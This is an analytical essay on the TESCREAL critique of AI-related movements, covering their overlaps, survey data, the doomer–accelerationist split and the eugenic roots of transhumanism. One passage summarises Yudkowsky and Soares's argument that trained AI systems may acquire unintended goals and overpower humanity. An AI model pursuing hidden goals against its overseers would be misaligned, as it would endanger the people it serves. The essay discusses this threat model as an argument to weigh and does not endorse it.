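These objections seriously weaken what Torres wrote in 2021. A complete halt to innovation would prevent future vaccines and cleaner stoves as well as dangerous machines, and Torres says little about how people would live afterwards. But Brennan sometimes treats a halt as if it meant giving up existing technology. Hospitals could keep their ventilators even if nobody invented a better one. The deaths from a halt would mostly be those that later inventions could have prevented, and nobody can say with much confidence whether they would outnumber the deaths in the catastrophe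 Torres expects.

Brennan also allows that Torres may only mean that we should avoid especially dangerous technologies, an idea Bostrom had already developed. In their joint paper, Gebru and Torres ask for much less than a halt. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose, which would still allow a company to build software that reads X-rays or predicts the weather. Refuting Torres's earlier proposal does not refute that recommendation.

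### A polemical history

Torres often calls TESCREAL a secular religion that promises immortality and a heaven among the stars. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another forum post, traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century theology. Both comparisons are suggestive, but neither shows whether AI is dangerous.

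Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its narrative. He also said that few scholars have seriously engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the framework is fairly new, that people are using it more and more, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that there is good reason to be upset because the movement is powerful, dangerous and often racist.

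In the 2026 post, however, Torres admits that calling the acronym a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", because they and Gebru coined it for people they consider deeply problematic. One reader on LessWrong answered that the word "transhumanism" already covers the same beliefs without adding accusations of racism and sexism. Another disputed Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and guessed that fewer than 20% of technology workers are, though neither Torres nor the reader cites a survey.

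Torres challenges Lazar to explain how the race to build superintelligence began without mentioning all seven ideologies, and says it cannot be done. Even if Torres is right, Lazar could be right too, because an essential part of an explanation can still be a small part. A full explanation must also include the graphics chips that Nvidia first developed for video games, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translating English into German and French. Including them does not imply that gamers and translators are driving the race.

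## Do the seven movements form one bundle?

Torres has compared the bundle to a conurbation, a group of towns that have spread until nobody can say where one ends and the next begins. The comparison comes from the June 2023 article in Truthdig, and it leaves open what exactly the movements have in common. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs different evidence:

- Shared people. Members of one movement would be much likelier than similar outsiders to belong to the others.
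- Shared institutions and money. The same organisations and donors would support several of the movements.
- Shared beliefs. Someone who accepted the doctrines of one movement would probably accept those of the rest.
- Shared descent. The later movements would have grown out of the earlier ones, through people and writings that a historian can name.

Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, Leninists and social democrats both descend from nineteenth-century Marxism, but Soviet policy would have been a poor basis for predicting Swedish policy.

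### People and institutions

The movements' leaders overlap. Bostrom has some connection with all seven movements. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement, wrote the singularitarians' principles and founded LessWrong. Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, is a former Extropian who later worked for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres adds that before effective altruism existed, Ord wrote an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and took a job at Bostrom's institute. This weakens the argument that effective altruism grew entirely out of concern for the global poor.

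But people can share an employer and disagree about the main question. Goertzel knew the people who believed that an AGI would very probably destroy humanity unless its builders could prove its design safe, but in 2010 he published a blog post attacking this view, which he called the Singularity Institute's "scary idea".

A few well-connected people can also link movements whose members hardly overlap. Seven movements could each have 1,000 members, with ten leaders who belong to all seven and everyone else in only one. Then 99% of each movement's members would belong to none of the other six, but anyone who traced the connections between leaders would still find a single network. Gebru and Torres mostly studied leaders, so their evidence can't show whether the rest of the members overlap.

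Many ordinary members of these movements don't recognise themselves in the description. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." An effective altruist in Washington, commenting on Brennan's essay, said the acronym didn't match their own experience, though they admitted they knew few people in AI safety or in San Francisco.

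Habryka's joke is a good objection to the letter C. Torres calls cosmism "nearly identical" to longtermism, except that longtermists have a more explicit ethical theory. If so, Habryka may meet people with cosmist beliefs every day, but the C adds very little to the acronym. Extropianism raises a similar problem. Torres concedes that it is mostly defunct, and includes it because it shaped the later movements. Both letters may belong in a history of these ideas, but few people now belong to either group.

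Transhumanists, singularitarians, rationalists and longtermists have shared institutions. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel, and Altman has said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", according to Religion News Service. The effective altruists who pay for malaria nets are less involved in this network, although some large donors support the work of both groups.

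### What members believe

The best evidence about ordinary members comes from surveys, though these cover only part of the bundle. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by Ballan, summarises Julie Pedersen and David Moss's analysis of the latest Effective Altruism Survey, which dates from 2024 and had about 1,850 respondents. Around 70% of respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same about global health and poverty. At least about 40% must have chosen both, which means that many effective altruists who worry about AI also care about the poor.

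Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad causes. On average, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help people and 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals. (With another 10.0% for everything else, the averages add up to more than 100%, because not everyone answered for every category.)

The survey also asked whether our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Respondents split into two camps, which made the average answer neutral. Respondents were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Someone could reject that claim and still want to become posthuman, so the survey does not test Torres's view directly. It does suggest that you can't safely assume an effective altruist is a longtermist.

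Some of the beliefs go together, however. People who agreed with longtermism, accepted long shots and expected great value from digital minds also tended to give AI risk a higher priority and global poverty a lower one. Highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. So effective altruism seems to contain a cluster much like the one Torres describes, and it seems to be more common among highly engaged members. Leaders may have encouraged these priorities. Torres cites a former effective altruist who reported in Vox that leaders had tested a scorecard that gave community members points for working on problems like AGI safety and subtracted points for working on global poverty.

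These results depend heavily on who answers. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to sample at random, so the survey relies on volunteers, who are probably keener than average. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a different survey, in which active effective altruists considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. A researcher replying to that post looked at the more than 500 respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey who worked for effective altruist organisations, and the about 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The larger sample deserves more weight, but such different rankings from two surveys of committed members are worrying.

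Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, which is popular with rationalists, and about 5,500 of them let him publish their answers. The survey had more than three times as many respondents as the Effective Altruism Survey. But someone who reads the blog for its book reviews need not be a rationalist. To test properly whether the movements form one bundle, researchers would have to ask members of every surviving movement about the doctrines of all seven and count how many people accept each combination.

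### Do the doctrines fit together?

Hughes and Sennesh object that some of the philosophies are incompatible. There are certainly tensions between them:

- The early Extropians trusted spontaneous order and distrusted governments. A longtermist who wants a worldwide treaty on AI needs governments to have more power than they do now.
- Yudkowsky's original singularitarians had to work towards greater-than-human intelligence. The most famous rationalist, who is the same man, now wants everyone to stop.
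- A transhumanist who hopes to escape death personally has a reason to hurry. A total utilitarian could accept a delay of millions of years for a small gain in safety.
- Strong longtermists think the far future is the most important moral priority, whereas many effective altruists give their money to people who might otherwise die this year.

Most of these conflicts disappear if we choose milder versions of the doctrines. Without contradicting yourself, you could hope for a very long life, expect superintelligence, study your own biases, give a tenth of your income to charity and care about future generations. But consistency is a very weak connection, because all of those views are also consistent with unrelated beliefs, such as Buddhism.

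The movements would form a stronger bundle if accepting one doctrine gave you a reason to accept the next. Sometimes it does. If you think computers could run enormous numbers of happy minds, the case for longtermism gets stronger, because the future could contain many more happy lives. But you can revise your beliefs as evidence comes in, as the rationalists advise, or want charities to be effective, without having any reason to believe in posthumans or the singularity. The connections there are historical and social. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted people to think clearly about AI, so he taught them to reason and talked to them about AI.

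### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Torres has an answer to much of this. Gebru and Torres never claimed that everyone in a given movement thinks alike. Torres also counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they want to create posthumans, which excludes an effective altruist who only wants to prevent malaria and anyone who fears AI but wants humanity to stay roughly as it is. Gebru may not share this requirement.

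This is a fair clarification, but it makes part of the thesis, that TESCREALists want posthumans, true by definition. The surveys can't be evidence against that part, because any respondent who doesn't want posthumans isn't a TESCREAList under this definition.

Other parts of the thesis remain testable. Torres says that all TESCREALists want "a posthuman paradise among the stars" and want to reach it by creating artificial superintelligence (ASI). The definition mentions neither stars nor ASI, so someone who wanted posthumans without them would be a counterexample. One LessWrong reader, who has apparently been promoting mind uploading ideas for 30 years, was "very skeptical" that a singularity on Earth would lead to the maximum possible conquest of space. This reader is only a partial counterexample, because they were doubting a prediction and may still have liked the goal.

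Torres also predicts that transhumanists in Silicon Valley probably believe in the singularity, that people there who believe in the singularity probably think digital posthumans should colonise the universe, and that people who think so probably want to use ASI to do it. Surveys could test each step. Even if all three are right, the link between the first belief and the full set may be weaker than it sounds, because the uncertainty compounds. If "probably" means 80% each time, about 51% (0.8³) of these transhumanists hold the whole set of beliefs. If it means 60%, only about 22% do.

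Torres thinks critics exaggerate the differences between the seven ideologies because they look too closely. Torres asks readers to imagine a wall map of ideologies, six feet by four. The seven are in different places when viewed up close, but from across the room they seem to be in the same spot, more than five feet from Gebru and Torres's place on the map.

Brennan makes a very similar point by imagining someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, the right to criticise leaders and equality before the law, but would have no idea who was going to win the next election or what the winner would do. Grouping the seven movements together is fine for explaining why anyone wants superintelligence, but much less useful for predicting what a particular person will do about it.

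### Doomers and accelerationists

A "doomer" thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, while an "accelerationist" wants people to build it as fast as possible. Torres counts both as TESCREALists, so their disagreement is the strongest challenge to the idea that the bundle is a single thing.

The organised accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. It dates from a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

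The founders of e/acc base this goal on thermodynamics. They say that the universe tends towards greater entropy and that living things speed this up by using energy, so spreading life serves the universe's purpose. This is a bad argument, because the fact that something tends to happen doesn't give anyone a duty to help it happen. But the practical part of the programme doesn't depend on it. Supporters think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, and that many AI systems competing in a free market would be safer than systems under government control.

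In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Andreessen argues that markets and technology are the main sources of human welfare, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He includes "existential risk" in a list of enemy ideas, along with sustainability and tech ethics, and names Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". But he says that techno-optimists are not utopians, and titles one section "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". He looks forward to 50 billion people on Earth and many more on other planets, which resembles Torres's description of TESCREALism, but he does not mention uploading their minds, the most distinctive part of that description.

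Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't design a modern AI system in detail. They grow it, by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want.
2. A system that behaves well in training may still have acquired goals that nobody intended.
3. If such a system became much more capable than people, it would pursue those goals, and almost none of the possible goals require keeping humans alive.
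4. It would win any conflict with us.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't matter which company or country builds superintelligence first. They want a worldwide halt, backed by military force, under a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without inspection. They also suggest making people intelligent enough to solve the problem, which is a transhumanist idea. But the argument that everyone would die doesn't depend on transhumanism or on the value of future generations.

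| | Andreessen's manifesto | Effective accelerationism | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of doom | Treats the worry as an enemy idea | Negligible | Nearly certain, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods |
| Policy | No slowing down | No regulation | A worldwide halt, by force if necessary |
| Posthumans | Hopes for many more humans, with machines to help them | Welcome, even as replacements for us | Not needed for the book's argument; Yudkowsky wants them if they share human values |
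| The market | The best way to organise a technological economy | Makes AI safer | Competition makes disaster more likely |

### A family dispute?

Torres calls the doomer and accelerationist worldviews "identical twins" apart from one significant difference. Both Yudkowsky and Verdon want conscious posthumans to spread through the universe, but Yudkowsky insists that the superintelligence must share our values. Once he was sure of that, he would want to build it as soon as possible. Torres told Religion News Service that "family disputes can be vicious", even between people who agree about nearly everything else.

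Brennan thinks it is dishonest to group Andreessen with the AI safety community because their disagreement about AI seems important. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone, or take apart the asteroid belt to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy.

Brennan may be underestimating how much Andreessen expects from AI. Brennan's earlier essay lists several assumptions that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share, including that the future will become very strange very quickly. Andreessen has also written that AI could help us cure all diseases and travel to other stars, which would be much more than another internet. Brennan concedes some of the resemblance, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran".

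A calculation shows how Torres and Brennan could both be right. Suppose two people agree that a good superintelligence would be worth 100 points, human extinction −100 and no superintelligence 0. The first thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, so building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98. The second thinks the chance is 95%, which gives 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 100 = −90. The first should therefore want to build superintelligence and the second should want to ban it, even though they have the same values.

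This is a reasonable model of Yudkowsky's dispute with Andreessen, but a poor one of his dispute with Verdon. According to Torres, Verdon has no problem with an ASI replacing humanity, as long as it is conscious and spreads beyond Earth. He would therefore give a much higher score to at least some futures in which humans are extinct. If he gave them 100 points, no evidence about whether an ASI would kill us could change his mind. Torres mentions this difference but treats it as small. It is enormous for anyone who wants to survive, and it is unrelated to Andreessen's reasons for disagreeing with Yudkowsky.

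The two camps also fight each other in politics. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who want strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. After the attack on Altman's home that April, Andreessen illustrated his remark about an "apocalypse cult" with a photograph of Charles Manson. These conflicts don't refute Torres's argument, because Torres expects family disputes to be vicious.

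Safety advocates' choice of allies is better evidence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who is openly hostile to transhumanism. Yudkowsky held a public conversation with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. If safety advocates chose allies who shared their vision of the future, they would be unlikely to side with Bannon against other transhumanists. Their beliefs about the danger of superintelligence seem to matter more.

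On the other hand, the statement called for a ban only until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Torres would expect safety advocates to want this kind of condition. Torres's theory predicts that Yudkowsky would want to go ahead if researchers ever convinced him that they had solved the alignment problem, but Bannon probably still wouldn't want to.

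## Eugenics and the beginnings of transhumanism

Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements back to first-wave eugenics through transhumanism. The link between eugenics and transhumanism depends largely on three British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane, J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley. Between the world wars, they imagined that people would remake their own species. All three wrote about eugenics, but with different aims.

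### Galton and first-wave eugenics

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, studied the relatives of judges, scientists and other eminent men for his book *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He found that eminence ran in families and concluded that people mostly inherit their talent, though a judge's son also had his father's money and connections. Breeders had improved horses and dogs, so Galton thought a society could improve its people by encouraging the ablest to marry early and have many children. In an 1883 passage quoted in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér 2025), he complained that humanity had furthered evolution half unconsciously and did not yet see doing so as a "religious duty". According to *Christianity and Eugenics*, he thought any sentiments could count as a religion if they were strong enough to bind people to their duty.

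Eugenicists came to call Galton's approach "positive" eugenics. "Negative" eugenics meant preventing births among people they considered inferior. British campaigners tried both. The Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907, had more than 1,000 members by the start of the First World War. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) counts two early successes. One was an income tax rebate for parents, meant to help the middle classes afford more children. The other was the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let the authorities indefinitely confine people they classed as "feeble-minded". Tens of thousands of people eventually lived in institutions under the Act. The campaigners also wanted sterilisation, but Parliament rejected their bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

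American eugenicists had much more success. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law, partly on the evidence of geneticists, and the state sterilised Carrie Buck, a young woman it had wrongly classed as feeble-minded. California carried out about 20,000 of the roughly 64,000 American sterilisations. Germany's 1933 law led to roughly 400,000 sterilisations. Sweden, mostly under Social Democratic governments, sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of whom were pressured into it.

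Much of this could not have achieved even what eugenicists wanted. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and only those who inherit a particular gene variant from both parents. If people mate at random, the variant accounts for 1% of all copies of the gene, because 0.01 × 0.01 is one in 10,000. About 99% of those variant copies are in healthy carriers, whom a sterilisation law would miss. If no affected person ever had children, the variant's frequency after *n* generations would be 0.01 ÷ (1 + 0.01*n*). Halving the number of people with the condition would take about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, who had written that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", published figures of this kind in 1917, although he was a eugenicist himself.

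Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed the delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912. Sidney Webb, a leading socialist, argued that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire, because "he must interfere, interfere, interfere!" The American geneticist H. J. Muller moved to the Soviet Union, gave Stalin a copy of his eugenic book *Out of the Night*, and soon decided he should leave. Catholics and trade unionists were among the strongest opponents of eugenics in Britain. The unionists had good reason to oppose it, since eugenicists often targeted the urban poor.

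### Haldane, Bernal and Huxley

In 1923 Haldane, then a young biochemist at Cambridge, published *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a short book of predictions. He thought each great biological invention, such as the milking of cows, begins as a "perversion" and ends as a ritual that nobody questions. He also ridiculed the "eugenic official" of other people's utopias as a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer". A reviewer wrote in the Socialist Party of Great Britain's *What is the Future of Civilisation?* in 1925 that Haldane gave the eugenist "short shrift".

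But Haldane was mocking the method. He says the eugenist's ends will probably "be attained in a very different manner", through ectogenesis, the growth of babies outside the womb. He describes it in an essay by an imaginary undergraduate 150 years in the future. By then, according to the passage reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, "less than 30 per cent" of the country's children are born to women. A small number of superior men and women supply the eggs and sperm for each generation. The undergraduate adds that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because the "less desirable members of the population" were having more children, which was a standard eugenic fear. Haldane calls this student "rather stupid", so he may not have agreed with every word, but he presents these developments as probable.

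Haldane helped found Oxford's student eugenics society in 1913. He remained interested in eugenics for decades, but attacked its class bias and bad science. In 1924 he criticised eugenicists who opposed helping poor children at the expense of the rich, calling it "a curious policy" to fight the evils of inequality by perpetuating it. He also wrote that science justified many American eugenic measures about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. In *Heredity and Politics* (1938) he argued against compulsory sterilisation and Nazi race theory. Aylward and colleagues cite the historian Diane Paul's judgement that he and other left-wing critics objected to eugenics that served the existing social order, not to eugenics as such. Haldane became a Marxist only in the 1930s, so *Daedalus* is not really an example of Marxist futurism. *Daedalus* also contains a crude remark about "certain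 races" and their ideas of beauty.

Bernal, a crystallographer and a Communist since 1923, went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined people leaving the Earth for hollow spheres in space. When their bodies wore out, surgeons would move their brains into cylinders and connect them to mechanical limbs and senses, and eventually to one another. The people who stayed behind might live in a "human zoo", managed so well that they never noticed they were in one. Bernal considered eugenics inadequate for changes like these. He wrote that eugenists might in time produce beautiful, healthy and long-lived people, but that they "do not touch the alteration of the species". He expected selective breeding to be slow and limited by the biology of the human body.

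This partly supports Torres, who says that people like Huxley asked why anyone should stop at perfecting the human stock. Bernal asked almost the same question. But he was turning away from breeding, and his book has much more in common with later transhumanist ideas about uploading and space settlement than with anything the Eugenics Society proposed.

Huxley is the strongest link between eugenics and transhumanism, because he campaigned for eugenics throughout his career. He became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. In *The Science of Life*, Huxley, H. G. Wells and Wells's son blamed much vice, disease and poverty on "pockets of evil germ-plasm" (quoted in *‘More evolved than you’*). They thought the state could bribe or otherwise persuade people they called "unteachables"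 to accept sterilisation. Huxley insisted that the operation should be voluntary, though it is doubtful whether a very poor person can freely refuse a bribe.

He also argued against racial science. *We Europeans* (1935), which he wrote with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon, attacked Nazi doctrine and proposed replacing the word "race" with "ethnic group". He blamed poverty for class differences that older eugenicists had attributed to heredity, and wanted better food, housing and schools for everyone. Dunér points out that these arguments were partly eugenic. Huxley thought that if everyone grew up in equally good conditions, the remaining differences would be genetic, and a scientific eugenics could begin. In 1936 he still thought that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament.

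In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, Huxley wrote that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but that the organisation should help ensure that the unthinkable might "at least become thinkable". After the war, Muller promoted artificial insemination with sperm from men he considered superior, and described this and cloning as forms of "germinal choice", according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. Huxley also favoured insemination from selected donors.

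Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" (1957) gives little sign of this connection to eugenics. He describes transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. His suggestions include education, beautiful towns and techniques of "spiritual development". He says the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity", which sounds eugenic, but he infers that the world needs a policy to limit population growth, and says nothing about who should have children. He makes the connection in other writings. He used "transhumanism" for a view he had been developing since the 1910s, that humanity must take charge of its own evolution, and he continued to regard eugenics as one way to do so.

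### Who coined "transhumanism"?

Many writers date Huxley's first use of the word "transhumanism" to 1927, when he published *Religion Without Revelation*. Dunér thinks this is a mistake, probably caused by the book's revised edition of 1957. She found the word in a private note of 11 February 1951, where Huxley says that T. S. Eliot had used "transhuman" in *The Cocktail Party* and asks, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used it publicly in a lecture in Washington that April.

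Others had used the word, or similar ones, before Julian Huxley. Dante made up an Italian verb for passing beyond the human, and an English translator used "transhuman" for it in 1814. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in 1937 to mean an alliance of different humanisms, without reference to evolution. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous, who could have passed the word on, but nobody has shown that he did. The Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used "transhumanism" in 1940, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whom Huxley knew, had been writing "trans-humain" since the late 1930s.

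Max More says that he coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light "years after". But a list of new words in a 1991 issue of his own magazine, *Extropy*, credits More with "transhumanism" and Huxley with "transhuman", which Huxley had not coined. A similar list two years later credits nobody with "transhuman". One of the books that More recommended in 1990 also refers to "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". More could easily have come across "transhuman" this way and added "-ism" without having seen Huxley's 1957 essay, so his account may be literally true. Even so, that would not make his movement independent of Huxley, whose name was already attached to the word More built on.

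### What the later movement inherited

Dunér's evidence shows how Huxley's influence passed from one book to another. In 1965 the science writer D. S. Halacy borrowed Huxley's idea of the transhuman for *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman*, a book about people who upgrade their bodies with machines. The psychologist Abraham Maslow also used the word "transhuman", and in 1967 he recommended Huxley's term "trans-humanistic" to a colleague. Halacy's and Maslow's books appear on the reading lists of F. M. Esfandiary, who taught futurism in New York and later renamed himself FM-2030. In 1989 FM-2030 published *Are You a Transhuman?*. More reviewed it favourably in *Extropy* that year, and his founding essay on transhumanism followed in 1990.

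Robert Ettinger, who started the movement to freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, belongs to a second line of transhumanist thought. He wrote of "transhumanity" in *Man into Superman* (1972) but could not remember where he had first come across the word "transhuman". He dismissed Wells's ideas about superhumans as "a very thin soup". He thought that eugenicists had expected change to come much too slowly, and that genetic engineering would improve people already alive.

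The extropians mostly inherited a way of looking at human beings. Like Huxley, they thought that our species was unfinished, that evolution was accelerating and that people should direct it, as Galton had also wanted. But the later transhumanists took little interest in the birth rates of different classes, and most did not want the government to decide who should have children. *Extropy* advertised a recorded lecture by More on how humankind could change its nature without "the oppression of central control and social engineering". One exception was FM-2030, who sometimes argued that humanity should decide jointly which genetic improvements to pursue.

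In its list of frequently asked questions, the World Transhumanist Association called the ideas of the pre-war eugenics movement "entirely contrary to the tolerant humanistic and scientific tenets of transhumanism", and rejected coercion, assumptions about race and class, and the hope of improving people quickly by selective breeding. This official statement is not evidence of what individual members believed. It clearly separates the Association from the Virginia authorities who sterilised Carrie Buck, but less clearly from Huxley, because he also opposed compulsory sterilisation and Nazi race theory. The historian Alison Bashford thinks the only real difference between Huxley's project and transhumanism is the place of the individual. Huxley wanted to improve the species, while modern transhumanists generally want people to choose improvements for themselves or their children, which critics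 call liberal eugenics.

Some transhumanist arguments closely resemble those of earlier eugenicists. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents would feel closer to a child conceived with carefully chosen sperm. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancements had made "bright, beautiful, healthy, and happy". There is no sign that Bostrom took the idea from Brewer, and two people who want to improve children could easily think of it independently.

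Historians disagree about how much Huxley mattered. Elise Bohan calls the link between his use of the word and the modern movement an "error", but according to Dunér she bases this on remarks by More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, who had reasons to play the link down. Dunér thinks that the movement would probably have developed in much the same way if Huxley had never used the word, but that he helped to make its central ideas familiar. Dunér's view fits the evidence best, because the documented links are books and vocabulary, and there is no record of a eugenics society founding or paying for the organisations of the 1980s and 1990s.

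### How far the descent reaches

The case gets weaker as it moves away from transhumanism:

| Movement | Connection with first-wave eugenics | Other main sources | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Huxley, and the books that carried his ideas | Science fiction, cryonics, computing | Real, but indirect after Huxley |
| Extropianism | The same books, through FM-2030 and others | Libertarian politics | Indirect |
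| Cosmism | Tsiolkovsky favoured selective breeding, but Goertzel took few details from the Russians | Science fiction, Buddhism, AI | Weak |
| Singularitarianism | Yudkowsky's time among the extropians | Good's argument about machines that design machines | Weak |
| Rationalism | Former extropians among its early writers | Psychology and probability theory | Weak |
| Longtermism | Bostrom's transhumanism | Moral philosophy | Partial, through one of its two main sources |
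| Effective altruism | Colleagues and donors with transhumanist interests | Singer's work on poverty | Very weak |

If strictly judged by descent, genetics and statistics would also count as eugenic, though few people describe them that way. The first two presidents of Britain's Genetical Society, Balfour and Punnett, both belonged to the Eugenics Education Society, and Galton and his followers invented much of modern statistics. Both fields are therefore much more directly connected with eugenics than rationalism is. Gebru and Torres also make a separate argument, which does not depend on Huxley, that eugenic ideas entered AI through intelligence testing.

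Longtermism is harder to place because it drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit as well as on Bostrom's transhumanism. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity with one that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. This argument doesn't depend on posthumans, so someone could accept it and become a longtermist without having heard of Huxley.

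Effective altruism has the least connection with eugenics. Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972, in response to the refugee crisis in East Bengal. He argued that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give money to save people who are starving far away. This is almost the opposite of the eugenicist fear that the poor have too many children. Many disability activists do call Singer a eugenicist, because he thinks parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. But he bases that conclusion on his views about suffering and what makes killing wrong, not on a wish to improve the human stock.

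## Does an idea's origin count against it?

Even if historians confirmed every link that Gebru and Torres draw between first-wave eugenics and the companies building AGI, someone would still have to explain why those links matter. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they don't, and accuses the critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from.

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach published a book that drew a similar distinction between how people discover a theory and how they justify it. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, notes that Reichenbach seems to have had a personal reason. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

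Nazi smoking policy is also a good example of the fallacy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that Germany under Hitler was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that its scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. It would be silly to oppose a modern ban because the Nazis had one, since plenty of people who were not Nazis have found that smoking is harmful.

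### Debunking

Origins do sometimes matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. If you learned that someone had slipped you the pill, you should stop trusting your belief until you had looked the battle up. Philosophers call this kind of argument genealogical debunking. Guy Kahane set out its form in 2011, and with a proviso about other evidence it goes roughly like this:

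1. People hold belief B because of process P. (Causal)
2. P does not track the truth about B. (Epistemic)
3. Their belief in B is therefore unjustified, unless it has independent support.

A process fails to track the truth if it would have produced a belief just as readily had the belief been false. Suppose you give a belief B a 5% chance of being true, then learn that a community of clever people believe it. If they had a 90% chance of coming to believe B if it was true and a 30% chance if it was false, the odds triple from 1:19 to 3:19, and you should give B about 14%. If they had a 90% chance either way, their agreement is not evidence about B. You should then stay at 5% rather than drop to zero, because debunking only removes a reason to believe B.

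Effective altruists can't easily reject the method of discrediting a belief by its origin, because Singer uses it. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer argues that our ancestors could kill only at close range, so we evolved to recoil from pushing people, and this reaction is not evidence about right and wrong. Kahane replies that evolution also shaped the moral beliefs that utilitarians rely on. Singer's argument may therefore undermine all of ethics, not just the views that compete with utilitarianism.

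Srinivasan doubts that debunking works even against a single belief. In her example, a man tells a feminist that she holds her views only because of left-wing indoctrination. She answers that she reached them by reflecting on women's experiences, including her own. He can object that she assumes feminism is true in calling this a good method, but his charge of indoctrination assumes that feminism is false. A longtermist accused of absorbing the prejudices of Oxford philosophers could reply the same way.

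Srinivasan points out that the debunker's standards have a history too. One such standard is that you know something only if your method could not easily have misled you. She says people are much more likely to accept this if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford.

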